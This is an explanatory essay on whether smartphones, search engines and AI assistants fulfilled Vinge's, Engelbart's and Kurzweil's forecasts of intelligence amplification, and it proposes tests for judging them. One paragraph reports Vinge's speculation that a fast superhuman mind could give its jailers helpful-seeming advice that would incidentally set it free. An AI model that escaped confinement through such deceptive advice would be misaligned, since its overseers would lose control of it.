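# Whether search engines, smartphones and AI assistants fulfilled the forecasts of intelligence amplification

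## What did forecasts of intelligence amplification predict?

Intelligence amplification means using technology to increase what a person can do intellectually. The technology can be anything from a good filing system to an electrode in the brain. Amplification research tries to help people think better, or at least get better answers, whereas artificial intelligence research aims to build a machine that thinks on its own. Engineers and psychologists have worked on amplification since the 1950s under several names, including man-computer symbiosis, augmentation and "IA".

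Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that technology would soon produce intelligence greater than any human's. One way this could happen, he wrote, was through people and computers working more closely together. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He used "the Singularity" for the change that would follow, when minds smarter than ours drive progress and human models of the future stop working.

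Most of that window has now passed. Billions of people have a search engine on their phones, and many also have an AI assistant, a general-purpose system that takes instructions in ordinary language and is built on a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text). Some people think the forecast was about tools like these. The writer Piero Scaruffi comes close to that view in *Intelligence is not Artificial* (2018). He is skeptical of claims for AI but thinks "augmented intelligence" has succeeded beyond its founders' hopes, with the search engine as a good example. Others point out that Vinge forecast superhuman intelligence, and that people who can look up facts on a phone don't obviously have it.

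### Ability with the tool and without it

Assisted performance is what a person achieves while using a tool, and unaided ability is what the same person achieves after the tool is gone. If a pupil gets all forty long divisions right with a calculator and twelve right after the teacher takes it away, the pupil's assisted performance is forty and unaided ability is twelve.

In 1991, Gavriel Salomon, David Perkins and Tamar Globerson's article *Partners in Cognition* distinguished effects *with* a technology, which a person gets while working with it, from effects *of* a technology, the lasting changes that working with it leaves in the person. The two can change independently. Years of calculator use could improve assisted performance and weaken unaided ability, while a good tutoring program could raise the unaided ability of a pupil who never uses it again. The article also points out that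 an evaluator can grade the partnership as a single unit or assess what each partner contributed, and this choice may well affect how intelligent the partnership appears.

Most forecasters of intelligence amplification promised that people would perform better with the tools' help, though few said so explicitly. Scaruffi does, arguing that the tools did not necessarily make people more intelligent and that the gain lies in what a person and a device can achieve together.

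### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), supplied the metaphor. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, started from the observation that human intelligence has a ceiling. Testers found few people with an IQ above 150 and, he wrote, nobody at all above 200, so it was no use waiting for another Napoleon or Archimedes to sort out society's problems. The Romans had been in the same position with muscle, and breeding stronger slaves would not have got them far. What worked in the end was the steam engine, which lets a small force control a large one. Ashby's modern workman has a thousand horsepower available and about a tenth of one in his own body. Apply that ratio of ten thousand to one to a brain-worker of IQ 100 and the result is an IQ of a million.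 (The figure is a flourish. IQ scores rank people against other people and don't multiply the way horsepower does.)

Ashby held that intelligence, for practical purposes, comes down to selection. A random process will eventually produce the answer to every problem, along with a vast number of wrong answers, and intelligence lies in rejecting the wrong ones. One can measure a selection in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of options. Ashby imagined needing a plumber and knowing only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green takes one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The amplification is that his one-bit selection led to a 15.6-bit selection by someone else.

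To build a machine on this principle, the designer first states what a solution would look like. Ashby's example was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and an income of over £500 a year for every family. The designer then couples the economy to a device that can come to rest only when those conditions hold, and that forces changes until they do. A toy version, the Homeostat, already existed. Its four interacting boxes of components searched through a random collection of some 300,000 settings until four needles settled at the centre. Ashby thought that building such machines "can start today", but he named no year for finishing one.

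It is a bit odd to say that Ashby's device amplifies a *person's* intelligence. TIME magazine, in *Intelligence Amplifier*, likened it to the engine of a bulldozer, which amplifies the muscle power of the man who controls it. But a bulldozer needs a driver the whole time it works, while Ashby's device runs by itself once its designer has set the goal and built it. The editor who introduced a later reprint of Ashby's paper remarked that AI researchers very commonly use the same basic process. In present-day terms, the device is closer to artificial intelligence than to intelligence amplification, and its owner need not understand anything better than before.

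In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later ran computing research for the US defence department, imagined a close partnership between people and computers. He took the term "symbiosis" from biology, where a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it cannot live without each other. When he logged his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He proposed that people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while a computer did the clerical work quickly enough to keep pace with them. He hoped that "in not too many years" people and computers would be very tightly coupled and would together think as no human brain ever had.

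Licklider gave rough dates for his forecasts. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. A study group working for the Air Force had estimated that AI would not do much militarily significant problem solving by itself before 1980, which he reckoned left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it. On that schedule, symbiosis would arrive around 1965 and be used until about 1980, though he added that the fifteen years "may be 10 or 500". He also pictured a "thinking center", 10 or 15 years ahead, that would combine the functions of a library and a computer, with a network connecting such centres to one another and to individual users. He assumed, however, that nobody would store all of the scientific literature in computer memory.

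Licklider's distinction between symbiosis and incomplete automation is still useful. Some systems of the 1950s were meant to be fully automatic but fell short, so their human operators did only what engineers had failed to automate. Licklider wrote that these operators were there "more to help than to be helped", and he did not consider such systems symbiotic.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, published *Augmenting Human Intellect* in 1962. He wanted to increase people's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their purposes and solve it. This included solving problems faster and solving ones that had been out of reach. He proposed improving the whole system of a trained person and their language, tools and working methods. Engelbart took up Ashby's idea of amplifying intelligence and specified that the extra intelligence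 would belong to this system, with the language, tools and methods as the amplifier. To show how much thinking depends on tools, he tied a pencil to a brick. Writing became so slow and clumsy that, he argued, a civilisation with only brick-pencils would have kept different records and probably had different ideas.

Engelbart promised no date. His research plan would begin by augmenting computer programmers, so that each improvement would help them make the next. Scaruffi contrasts Engelbart's school with John McCarthy's artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford, which he associates with the claim that machines would soon replace humans. He credits Engelbart's side with the graphical interface, the personal computer, the Internet and Siri. That is too generous, since many others helped create the Internet. The split was real, though, and Vinge was still using the distinction thirty years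 later.

### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vinge had been writing about the Singularity for a decade before his 1993 essay. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first on the subject in print, and a 2007 talk on what to expect if the Singularity does not happen. He wrote the 1993 essay for a symposium in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers wanted speculative, far-term ideas and invited keynote speakers who had made their names in two different fields. The essay was therefore a provocation for an audience that had asked for one, which is a reason not to hold Vinge to every clause, although he did mean the dates.

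Vernor Vinge saw four ways that greater-than-human intelligence could arise. Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as one superhuman entity. And interfaces between computers and people "may become so intimate that users may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent".

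That last sentence describes what can be called the amplification route, and the state it leads to is its endpoint. The forecast mixes vague, hedged wording with a very strong claim. "May" appears twice, "reasonably" leaves open who would judge, and "intimate" has no stated measure. But Vinge applied "superhumanly intelligent" to the users themselves, whereas Engelbart had been careful to attribute the greater intelligence to the system.

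Vinge argued that the computer, network and interface routes all depend largely on better hardware, that hardware had improved along an "amazingly steady curve" for decades, and that greater-than-human intelligence would therefore appear within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had teased AI enthusiasts for having said "within thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". The event is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any of the four means. He gave no separate date for interfaces and no probability for the 2005–2030 range.

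Vinge expected intelligence greater than ours to speed up progress, including progress in making still greater intelligence. He quoted the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 had defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, and had thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the change. Without it, he wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He thought that world would probably look like a golden age. Hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever "wake up", though commercial signal processing might be awesome.

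Vinge expected to see signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs until true technological unemployment finally arrived. Ideas would also spread faster. When he began writing, radical ideas took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed to him closer to eighteen months, though he acknowledged that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

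The essay's section headed "Intelligence Amplification" is much looser than its opening list. Vinge used the term there for both computer networks and human-computer interfaces, and he said that amplification was already under way, mostly unrecognised by the people developing it. He counted every improvement in people's ability to get information and pass it on as "in some sense" an increase over natural intelligence, a standard that the telephone and the public library also meet. He also claimed that "even now" a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation, without a network connection, could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test, but he reported no trial of this. He was describing 1993, twelve years before his forecast window opened, so a top test score with a computer's help can't have been what he meant by the Singularity.

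Vinge thought amplification was very likely "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, and that building up from within ourselves ought to be easier than first figuring out what we are and then making machines that are all of that. As precedent, which he called conjectural, he cited Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals and Lynn Margulis's case for mutualism as a driving force in evolution. The argument is weak because it assumes that AI builders must understand the mind before they can make one, and Vinge doesn't seem to have held this assumption consistently. Earlier in the essay he guessed that the breakthrough might surprise the researchers themselves, and imagined them protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters". If a superhuman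 machine can arrive that way, nobody needs to work out first what people are, and much of the advantage of starting from a human being disappears. Vinge also didn't want anyone to neglect AI, since he expected each field to find applications in the other.

Vinge also distinguished weak from strong superhumanity while arguing that no one could keep a superhuman mind locked up. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human one but runs faster. If it thinks a million times faster than its jailers, it has years to come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set it free. Strong superhumanity involves more than speed, and he admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years of dog life, would produce any human insight. The only concrete feature he described was how strongly superhuman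 entities would communicate. They would exchange thoughts at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows, and might copy and merge pieces of themselves.

He didn't say which kind the users of an intimate interface would be. Quick lookup and calculation resemble the weak kind, if either. Merging minds over fast links sounds like the strong kind, and unlike anything people do with a keyboard.

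Vinge had hoped that amplification would be the safer path, but he ended up unsure. An informal reviewer told him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also thought a mind built from scratch might conceivably be kinder than an enhanced human one, because millions of years of competitive evolution have shaped people.

### The projects he proposed

Vinge followed the argument with a list of research projects that looked more important from the amplification point of view. Seven of them were, he thought, within the reach of ordinary computer science departments:

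- Take problems that people normally hand to a machine alone, such as hill-climbing (searching for the highest point on a surface by moving upwards, often in many dimensions), and design displays and controls that let human intuition steer the search.
- Aim in computer art for a real merging of the machine's graphics with human taste, going beyond labour-saving tools for artists.
- Let teams of a human and a computer play in chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone, and Vinge wanted to know what a person could do with that power.
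- Develop interfaces that give access to computers and networks without keeping the user in one spot in front of a screen.
- Make decision support systems more symmetrical. He found the existing ones too much like oracles, and wanted the user to guide the program as much as the program informs the user.
- Use local networks and group software to build teams that are more effective than their members, and think of such a team as a "combination organism".
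- Exploit the worldwide Internet as a combined human and machine tool.

Vinge noted that computing away from the desk suited commercial interests so well that many people were already working on it. He had the highest hopes for the Internet, where he said progress was fastest and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". In a slightly edited version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he kept the interface sentence and the 2005–2030 window unchanged and still called Internet progress the fastest on the list, but left out the remark about reaching the Singularity first.

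Vinge's remaining projects connected computers directly to the nervous system, using what are now called brain-computer interfaces. These devices read signals from the nervous system, or write signals to it, without going through the muscles or senses. He began with artificial limbs because engineers could already make transducers between nerve and silicon and the market was obvious. He thought links into the brain itself might be feasible at low data rates, since people learn flexibly and the electrodes might not have to hit exactly the right neurons. Even 100 bits per second, he wrote, would be of great use to stroke victims who otherwise had to use menus.

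The optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but tapping it would require detailed knowledge of how vision is wired and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel to those the brain already has would be far harder. That difficulty led him to suggest giving animal embryos access to simulated neural structures while their brains are still forming. In the long run, this might produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities". He did not expect the first years of such work to amplify intelligence.

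Vinge did not give a date for any of the projects, ordinary or surgical. He also did not say which of them the endpoint would need, or whether finishing all seven ordinary ones would be enough.

### Kurzweil's worn and implanted computers

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had built reading machines and speech-recognition systems, was much more willing to give dates. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In 2009, he predicted, people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, in clothing, jewellery and pockets, connected by a wireless network. Some people would use displays built into their glasses, and speech would largely replace typing for producing text. By 2019 computers would be mostly invisible, three-dimensional displays in glasses or contact lenses would be routine, and people would deal with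 machines mainly by talking and gesturing. Scorers have disagreed ever since about how many of his forecasts for 2009 came true.

Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 devices would be implanted rather than just worn. Displays would sit in the eye, either permanently or like a removable lens. High-bandwidth connections would run directly to the brain, and implants that improve perception, memory and reasoning would be starting to become available. This is much more specific than anything Vinge wrote about interfaces, and the date is a year before the end of Vinge's forecast period.

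*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) revised some of these forecasts. Kurzweil now expected computers to disappear as separate objects by about 2010, with electronics woven into clothes and surroundings and images projected straight onto the retina. He replaced implants with nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell, which he expected to travel through the brain's capillaries around 2030 and exchange signals with neurons. They would produce virtual reality from inside the nervous system and extend the user's memory and thought. The non-biological part of a person's intelligence would then grow until it far outweighed the biological part.

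Kurzweil blurred Vinge's distinction between artificial intelligence and intelligence amplification, because he expected artificial intelligence itself to amplify people. He predicted that it would match human beings by 2029 and then merge with them. He dated the Singularity to 2045, when he expected the non-biological intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. His Singularity is a later milestone than Vinge's, which begins with the first intelligence greater than a human's.

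## What would have to be true for the forecast to count as fulfilled?

Vinge's forecast about interfaces contains several claims, and some could come true while others fail. Two people can agree on every fact about phones and still disagree about whether Vinge was right, because they are judging different claims.

### Five claims in one forecast

Split up, the forecast comes to this:

1. Tools keep improving what people can do intellectually (the trend).
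2. Interfaces between people and computers become intimate (the condition).
3. The users of those interfaces become superhumanly intelligent (the endpoint).
4. Amplification gets to superhuman intelligence more easily than artificial intelligence does (the comparison).
5. All of this happens by 2030 (the date).

The trend could continue for another century without anybody reaching the endpoint. Vinge compared the difficulty of amplification and AI, and people don't always achieve the easier goal first. If companies spent a hundred times as much on AI as on interfaces, AI could arrive first even if Vinge was right that amplification was easier. That would be very hard to prove, since nobody can rerun history with the spending reversed.

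The date is also hard to apply to amplification alone, because Vinge's window covers all four of his routes. A machine that surpassed everybody in 2029 would make the date right without any amplification. Applying the 2030 deadline to interfaces in particular is an inference, though a natural one, because a forecast without a deadline can never fail.

Much of the room for dispute comes from a few words, including "in some sense", which Vinge used when he counted better access to information as a gain in intelligence. That qualifier makes it hard to think of an observation that would count against his claim. Without it, the claim is that people with better tools do better intellectual work, which could turn out to be false if, for instance, people found more facts but reasoned worse about them.

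"May become" is a different kind of hedge. Vinge seems to have thought of amplification as a serious contender, without predicting that it would be the route that worked. He gave the existence of several routes as a reason for confidence that the event would occur, and a route with a negligible chance of success would add nothing to that confidence. If he had meant only that intimate interfaces were possible, interfaces could have stayed as they were in 1993 without refuting him.

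Vinge wrote in 1993 that interfaces may become so intimate that users may reasonably be considered superhuman. This defines the necessary intimacy by its result, so a scorer can't first check whether interfaces are intimate enough and then check whether users are superhuman. A scorer can still measure how close the connection has become, in seconds of delay or bits per second, but Vinge didn't specify how close is enough.

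The remaining phrase, "reasonably be considered", could require only that some sensible person could describe the users as superhuman, or it could require that no sensible person could deny it. Most of the disagreement about phones and AI assistants concerns cases that meet the first standard but not the second.

### Three tests

The wording won't settle the matter, so tests that don't depend on it are useful. Let P be a person's score on a task when working alone, T the tool's score alone, and C their score together.

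Augmentation means that C is greater than P, so the person does better with the tool than without it. Synergy means that C is greater than both P and T, so the person with the tool also beats the tool alone. The third test requires C to be greater than the score of the best unaided person across intellectual fields, from proving theorems to writing novels.

Suppose a junior lawyer finds 60 of the 100 errors in a long contract, a program finds 80, and the best contract lawyer in the country finds 90. If the junior and the program together find 70, there is augmentation but no synergy, because they do better than the junior alone but worse than the program alone. If they find 85, there is synergy. If they find 95, they have also beaten the best unaided lawyer, though only at checking contracts.

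Augmentation applies to the trend. It is an easy test, which a person doing long division with a pencil passes. Synergy applies to the condition, since a close partnership should produce something that neither partner can produce alone. It is also relevant to the comparison between amplification and AI. Vinge was asking for synergy when he proposed chess teams in which a person would use the program's power "to get something even better". The third test applies to the endpoint and must be passed by the forecast's date.

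The tests get harder in that order, except that a pair can pass the third without synergy. If a program finds all 100 errors by itself and a junior lawyer copies out its list, together they beat every unaided lawyer, yet the lawyer contributes nothing. It would be more natural to call the program superhumanly intelligent than the lawyer. Evidence for Vinge's endpoint would therefore have to include synergy as well as a score beyond the best humans, because without synergy the success may be due to artificial intelligence rather than intelligence amplification.

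The phrase "the ablest unaided humans" adapts "any man however clever", from a definition by I. J. Good that Vinge quoted with approval. Good was defining a machine, but Vinge used the word "superhuman" for both machines and the users of interfaces, and he gave no sign that he wanted a lower standard for users. The requirement of breadth excludes calculators, which let anyone multiply faster than the greatest mental arithmetician but which nobody thinks brought about the Singularity.

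The word "unaided" also matters, because comparing tool users with people who have no tool keeps the baseline from moving. In a 1998 debate about Vinge's concept of the singularity on the Extropians email list, Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity will always be in the future (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). People with better tools consider themselves ordinary humans and can see further ahead, so the horizon moves as they approach it. If Lorrey's moving baseline were used for scoring, no amplification forecast could ever succeed, because once everybody has the tool nobody stands out.

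Vinge replied to the horizon idea in the same discussion that the coming change would very likely be on the order of the difference between a chimpanzee (or, he joked, a goldfish) and a human. He conceded that "augmented participants might take it in stride", which is a good reason not to settle the matter by asking users whether they feel superhuman. His comparison also suggests that the third test is, if anything, a bit lenient. A user who slightly surpassed the best living physicist and the best living novelist would pass it, but would still be much closer to them than they are to a chimpanzee.

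It makes sense to test a single person with their tools rather than a group. In the 1998 discussion, Damien Sullivan argued that the singularity had in effect already happened, because companies make things that no single person can fully understand, such as a Boeing 747. A chief executive, he wrote, has a human consciousness but makes decisions based on superhuman amounts of earlier processing. Vinge wasn't hostile to this idea. He recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference had said that the version in which people and their networks form the superhuman entity happened centuries ago. But Vinge always listed networks as a separate route from interfaces, and the sentence about interfaces is about their users. If teams counted, the builders of medieval cathedrals would pass the third test, and the forecast would have come true before anyone made it.

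Finally, a scorer has to decide how much time to allow. Vinge gave speed some weight, since his "weak" superhumanity consists only of faster thinking. A person who does a day's library work in ten minutes has certainly improved on the trend. Whether that person has also beaten the best unaided scholar depends on whether the scholar gets ten minutes or a year.

### What Vinge said later

Vinge returned to the subject many times between 1998 and 2011, mostly in talks whose notes he posted online. These later statements are imperfect evidence of what he meant in 1993, since people revise their views and forget. But he made them before AI assistants existed, so he can't have adjusted them to fit the products people now argue about.

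The 1998 discussion offers the most support for scoring the forecast generously. In his replies to Finney and colleagues, Vinge roughly classified possible futures, including one category in which the singularity doesn't happen "or is not recognizable". He agreed that amplification might develop slowly, and that it might also arrive unnoticed from research that didn't seem relevant. If that is right, the absence of a dramatic moment is not evidence against the forecast. But a scorer can't give credit for an event that nobody can recognise, and Vinge put it in the same category as the singularity not happening. Hanson had assumed that Vinge had a specific analysis in mind. He gave up on the exercise in some frustration, concluding that by singularity Vinge "seems to just mean" that big changes will come when we get superhumans. That reading at least ties the concept to superhumans rather than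 to gadgets.

In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) warned computing professionals against believing any "single grand projection". He recommended that planners work out several credible scenarios and then watch for symptoms of each. The singularity was one of his four scenarios, and he considered it the most likely of those that weren't disasters. This makes the forecast more modest than the 1993 essay alone would suggest. It also fits badly with declaring that a scenario has come true because a few symptoms have appeared, since symptoms should be expected before it does.

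His notes for that talk also described the amplification scenario as the "radical endpoint" of research on interfaces between humans and computers. Vinge (2005) used the phrase again in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, and wrote that the essential change would be "the development of creativity and intellect that surpasses present-day humans". The term "present-day" addresses the problem of Lorrey's moving horizon by fixing the comparison at the people alive when Vinge was speaking. He listed two stories about the amplification endpoint, neither of which is about looking things up quickly: Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (1962), the earliest story he knew of about linking a computer to a brain, and his own "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), whose hero is a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence.

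The September talk also contains the passage that best supports people who think the transition is already under way. Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors, from a soft takeoff that lasts years, "perhaps even with the exact beginning and end points a matter of debate". He hoped for a soft takeoff, and amplification appealed to him partly because it might let researchers keep up with events. A defender of the forecast can therefore say that phones mark the disputed beginning of a soft takeoff, and that Vinge expected people to argue about whether it has happened. This is a fair point about the start of the transition but a much weaker one about its end, because people can disagree about the year in which users surpassed present-day humans only if users did surpass them at some point.

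In 2008 Vinge wrote an essay for a special issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduced his five scenarios, any of which he thought could happen by 2030. They were the four routes of 1993 and a new one, a network of tiny embedded processors. He described amplification in one sentence: "We enhance human intelligence through human-to-computer interfaces". That sentence sets no minimum level of enhancement, but the scenario presumably requires a superhuman result. Vinge offered it as one of five ways for the singularity to happen, and for both network scenarios he required the result to be effective enough "to be considered a superhuman being".

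Vinge (2010) reported that friends were asking him whether the singularity was on schedule. He still considered it the most likely non-catastrophic outcome and still expected it between 2005 and 2030. So five years into that window, when search engines were long established and the iPhone was three years old, he did not think it had already occurred. In his most demanding description of the singularity, in the same notes, technology would let people create, "or become", creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". This is almost exactly the third test. Under the heading of amplification, he asked how intimate the user interface could become and left the question open.

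Six months later, in a talk to librarians, Vinge (2011) cited the popularity of smartphones as evidence of how far amplification had progressed, calling it "the most spectacular manifestation of progress along this path". Phones could, in principle, focus the power of the Internet on one person's concerns in almost any place. Next, he said, searches would improve if the system knew where the user was looking and what the user was saying, as in his 2006 novel *Rainbows End*. The goal beyond that was access to information "as swift as natural human memory", and often solutions as fast as anyone could think of the problems.

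Vinge was enthusiastic about phones as *progress along* a path, but he went on to name two further stages that phones hadn't reached. Quoting only the first half of this passage as evidence of fulfilment would therefore be misleading. In the same notes he placed the creatures who surpass humans in "the fairly near future" and wrote that librarianship "may soon become a seamless aspect of cognition", so neither had happened yet. He had also reaffirmed his dates half a year before. If he had thought the smartphone fulfilled his forecast, this was the obvious occasion to say so, in front of an audience whose profession it would have transformed.

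Vinge's 2011 goal also makes "so intimate" somewhat less vague, because one can compare how long it takes to remember a friend's birthday with how long it takes to find it on a phone. This tests only how close the interface is, though, and a person with instant access to every library might still be no better than anyone else at deciding what to do with it. The second part of the goal, having solutions appear as fast as problems, goes beyond what search engines are meant to do and is closer to what people now ask of AI assistants.

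Vinge's later remarks are less favourable to amplification in the comparison with AI. In the 1998 discussion he ranked the possibilities by probability, though he called the exercise "really foolish". He put a very abrupt takeoff from fine-grained networks of processors first, no singularity because people never learn to manage complex software second, and amplification in a tie for third. In 2010 he remarked that enthusiasts had concentrated on the human-centred possibilities, which were only part of the range, and that the machine side had "a lot more headroom" than a few billion people. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Stewart Brand summarised a talk by Vinge, in Brand's words rather than Vinge's, as forecasting a transformation driven by artificial intelligences that soar past human capacity. Vinge doesn't seem to have inferred from his "much easier road" that amplification would get there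 first.

### How Engelbart and Kurzweil judged the results

Douglas Engelbart lived until 2013, long enough to see the smartphone, and did not think his programme was complete. Unlike Vinge, he judged progress by what he called collective IQ, the ability of groups to understand and solve complex, urgent problems. The three tests would therefore have interested him only if they compared organisations.

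By that standard, Engelbart saw real gains. In interviews published in *The Engelbart Hypothesis* (Landau and Clegg, 2009), he credited investment in the Internet's infrastructure with substantial global changes in "our collective capabilities". But he thought tools and human systems (customs, organisations, methods of working) had to evolve together, and he complained that people spend millions on newer and faster tools while doing little research on which investments would most improve human thinking. According to Landau and Clegg, he had described connected portable devices for looking up and sharing information on any subject as early as 1962, but only "bits and pieces" of his framework had emerged, in blogs, wikis and the like. If so, a phone fits one of his descriptions quite well but leaves most of his purpose unfulfilled.

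Engelbart's 1968 demonstration in San Francisco shows the collaboration he thought was missing. He had designed the system for people thinking together, so he and a colleague some miles away worked on the same document at once, each with his own pointer on the screen. The personal computers that followed mostly assumed one user. TidBITS's *Douglas Engelbart* described the early Macintosh, an isolated machine for one person, as "almost antithetical" to some of his core ideas, although people often trace the Macintosh back to him.

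Engelbart titled a lecture series "The Unfinished Revolution" and devoted a session to "missing pieces" in *Doug Engelbart's Colloquium at Stanford*. After his death, the Doug Engelbart Institute wrote that he would call the revolution "still in its infancy". Karabeg (2014) told students in *Doug Engelbart’s Unfinished Revolution* that Engelbart ended his life feeling that people had understood and implemented only 3.6 per cent of his vision. The figure is secondhand and can't have been measured that precisely, but it fits the other evidence that he considered the work unfinished.

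Engelbart did have an argument that could connect the trend to the endpoint. He liked to ask visitors what would happen if everyone and everything in the room became ten times larger. Most guessed that life would go on as before, but each person would weigh a thousand times more and be only a hundred times stronger, and so would be unable to stand up. He concluded that changes of scale in a complex system look quantitative at first but become changes in kind past some point. Perhaps making access to information a thousand times faster likewise produces a different sort of thinker. The argument shows that this could happen, but not where that point lies or whether phones are anywhere near it.

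Kurzweil has been far more generous about phones. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he responded to a question about linking brains to computers by saying that we already have devices that are "very literally brain extenders", most of them not physically connected, and that a child in Africa with a smartphone can reach all of human knowledge in a few keystrokes. He told Noema that he can now multiply his intelligence "thousands fold" with his smartphone. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil still lives in utopia*, a review of his 2024 book, gives the more modest example that phones augment memory because nobody has to remember driving directions.

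Kurzweil does not treat smartphones as the end point of his forecast. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) calls social media and smartphones "all-day companions" that connect most of the world's population. But it divides the history of the universe into six epochs and puts phones in the fourth, along with scrolls, because in that epoch people use external technology "from papyrus to hard drives" to help their brains. In the fifth, brain-computer interfaces merge human thought directly with digital technology. Kurzweil expects simple versions of these interfaces to affect daily life within about a decade, much as smartphones do now. He expects a link between the cloud and the upper layers of the neocortex (the brain's outer sheet, which does much of our thinking) in the 2030s, and in an interview with Fortune he gave the same decade for a direct connection made by nanobots.

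Kurzweil is not entirely consistent about what starts the fifth epoch. He also writes that it will begin when a machine passes the Turing test, in which judges exchanging text messages can't tell the machine from a person, and he has long forecast that for 2029. A machine could pass without any brain being connected to anything. His multipliers are hard to reconcile too. He expects the nonbiological parts of the mind, once connected, to supply "thousands of times more cognitive capacity" than the biological parts, about the factor he already claims for his phone. If the phone had multiplied his intelligence by thousands, connecting his brain in the 2030s would add little. More likely, the number for the phone measures how much information he can reach, and the number for the 2030s is meant to measure how much thinking he can do.

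## Does a tool outside the body count as part of a person's intelligence?

In 2014 Tim Wu, an American law professor, published a thought experiment about smartphones, which Alan Jacobs quoted at length in a hostile reply for The New Atlantis. An ordinary woman with a phone and an Internet connection sits behind a curtain, and a scientist asks an educated man from 1914 to judge her intelligence by asking her anything he likes. She can recite any passage of the Bible or Shakespeare, do hard sums in seconds, speak many languages with an odd accent, and describe almost any part of the Earth as if she were looking down on it. When he asks how God can be both good and omnipotent, she gives a complex theoretical answer. He concludes that humanity has become superintelligent in the past hundred years, and Wu added that he might even think it had reached a "singularity".

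The argument works only if the visitor's questions are a fair test of intelligence, the woman does brilliantly on them, and her answers count as hers even though the phone supplied them. She must also be typical of people today, or the visitor could learn nothing about humanity from her performance.

L. M. Sacasas, in The Frailest Thing's *Why A Life Made Easier By Technology May Not Necessarily Be Happier*, quoted Wu as saying that whether "we" are getting smarter depends on how one classifies "we". Wu says the technology writer Clive Thompson answers yes because he is "judging the cyborg", meaning a person's performance with tools, and Nicholas Carr answers no because he is "judging the man underneath", meaning the person's unaided ability.

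### Testing the woman behind the curtain

Carr replied in *The Reverse Turk*, a post on his blog Rough Type, that the woman's memory is "a parlor trick, a ruse". He compared her to the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton that amazed eighteenth-century audiences until they learned that a human chess master was hidden inside, making the moves. Wu's woman reverses the arrangement, since the human is visible and a small machine that answers the questions is hidden.

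Carr's comparison with the Turk is a good one, but it proves less than he wanted. The Turk's audiences were wrong about where the chess came from, but the chess was real, and anyone who lost to the machine had lost to a strong player. Wu's visitor likewise got correct sums and real Shakespeare. Carr's objection is about who deserves the credit, so someone who thinks the person and the phone should be judged together can accept that the visitor was tricked and still hold that view.

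One of Carr's readers made a more damaging point in the comments. People could already look things up in 1914, but it took them much longer. A woman of 1914 behind the curtain, with a large library, a few translators and a day to answer each question, could match most of the performance, so the visitor would mainly be impressed by the speed.

Jacobs thought the test reduced intelligence to calculation and retrieval, and that it worked only as long as the visitor stuck to questions a phone can look up. If the visitor asked the woman to clarify her answer about God, wondered whether she had presented the arguments fairly, or remarked that she had missed some relevant passages of Aquinas, the conversation could come to "a sudden and grinding stop". The visitor might also say that the question always reminds him of the Hallelujah Chorus, which has rung hollow for him since his son died in the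 first months of the war. The woman would then have to put the phone aside and respond as an empathetic human being, which, Jacobs wrote, a machine could not do.

This was a fair description of phones in 2014. An AI assistant of 2026 can clarify an answer, discuss Aquinas and write something tactful about the son. It can also handle difficult factual questions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that researchers compiled in late 2023. Specialists with doctorates scored 65 per cent and the best model scored 39 per cent, but within about a year the leading models had passed the specialists. If the woman had an assistant and a discreet earpiece, Jacobs's follow-up questions would probably not expose her.

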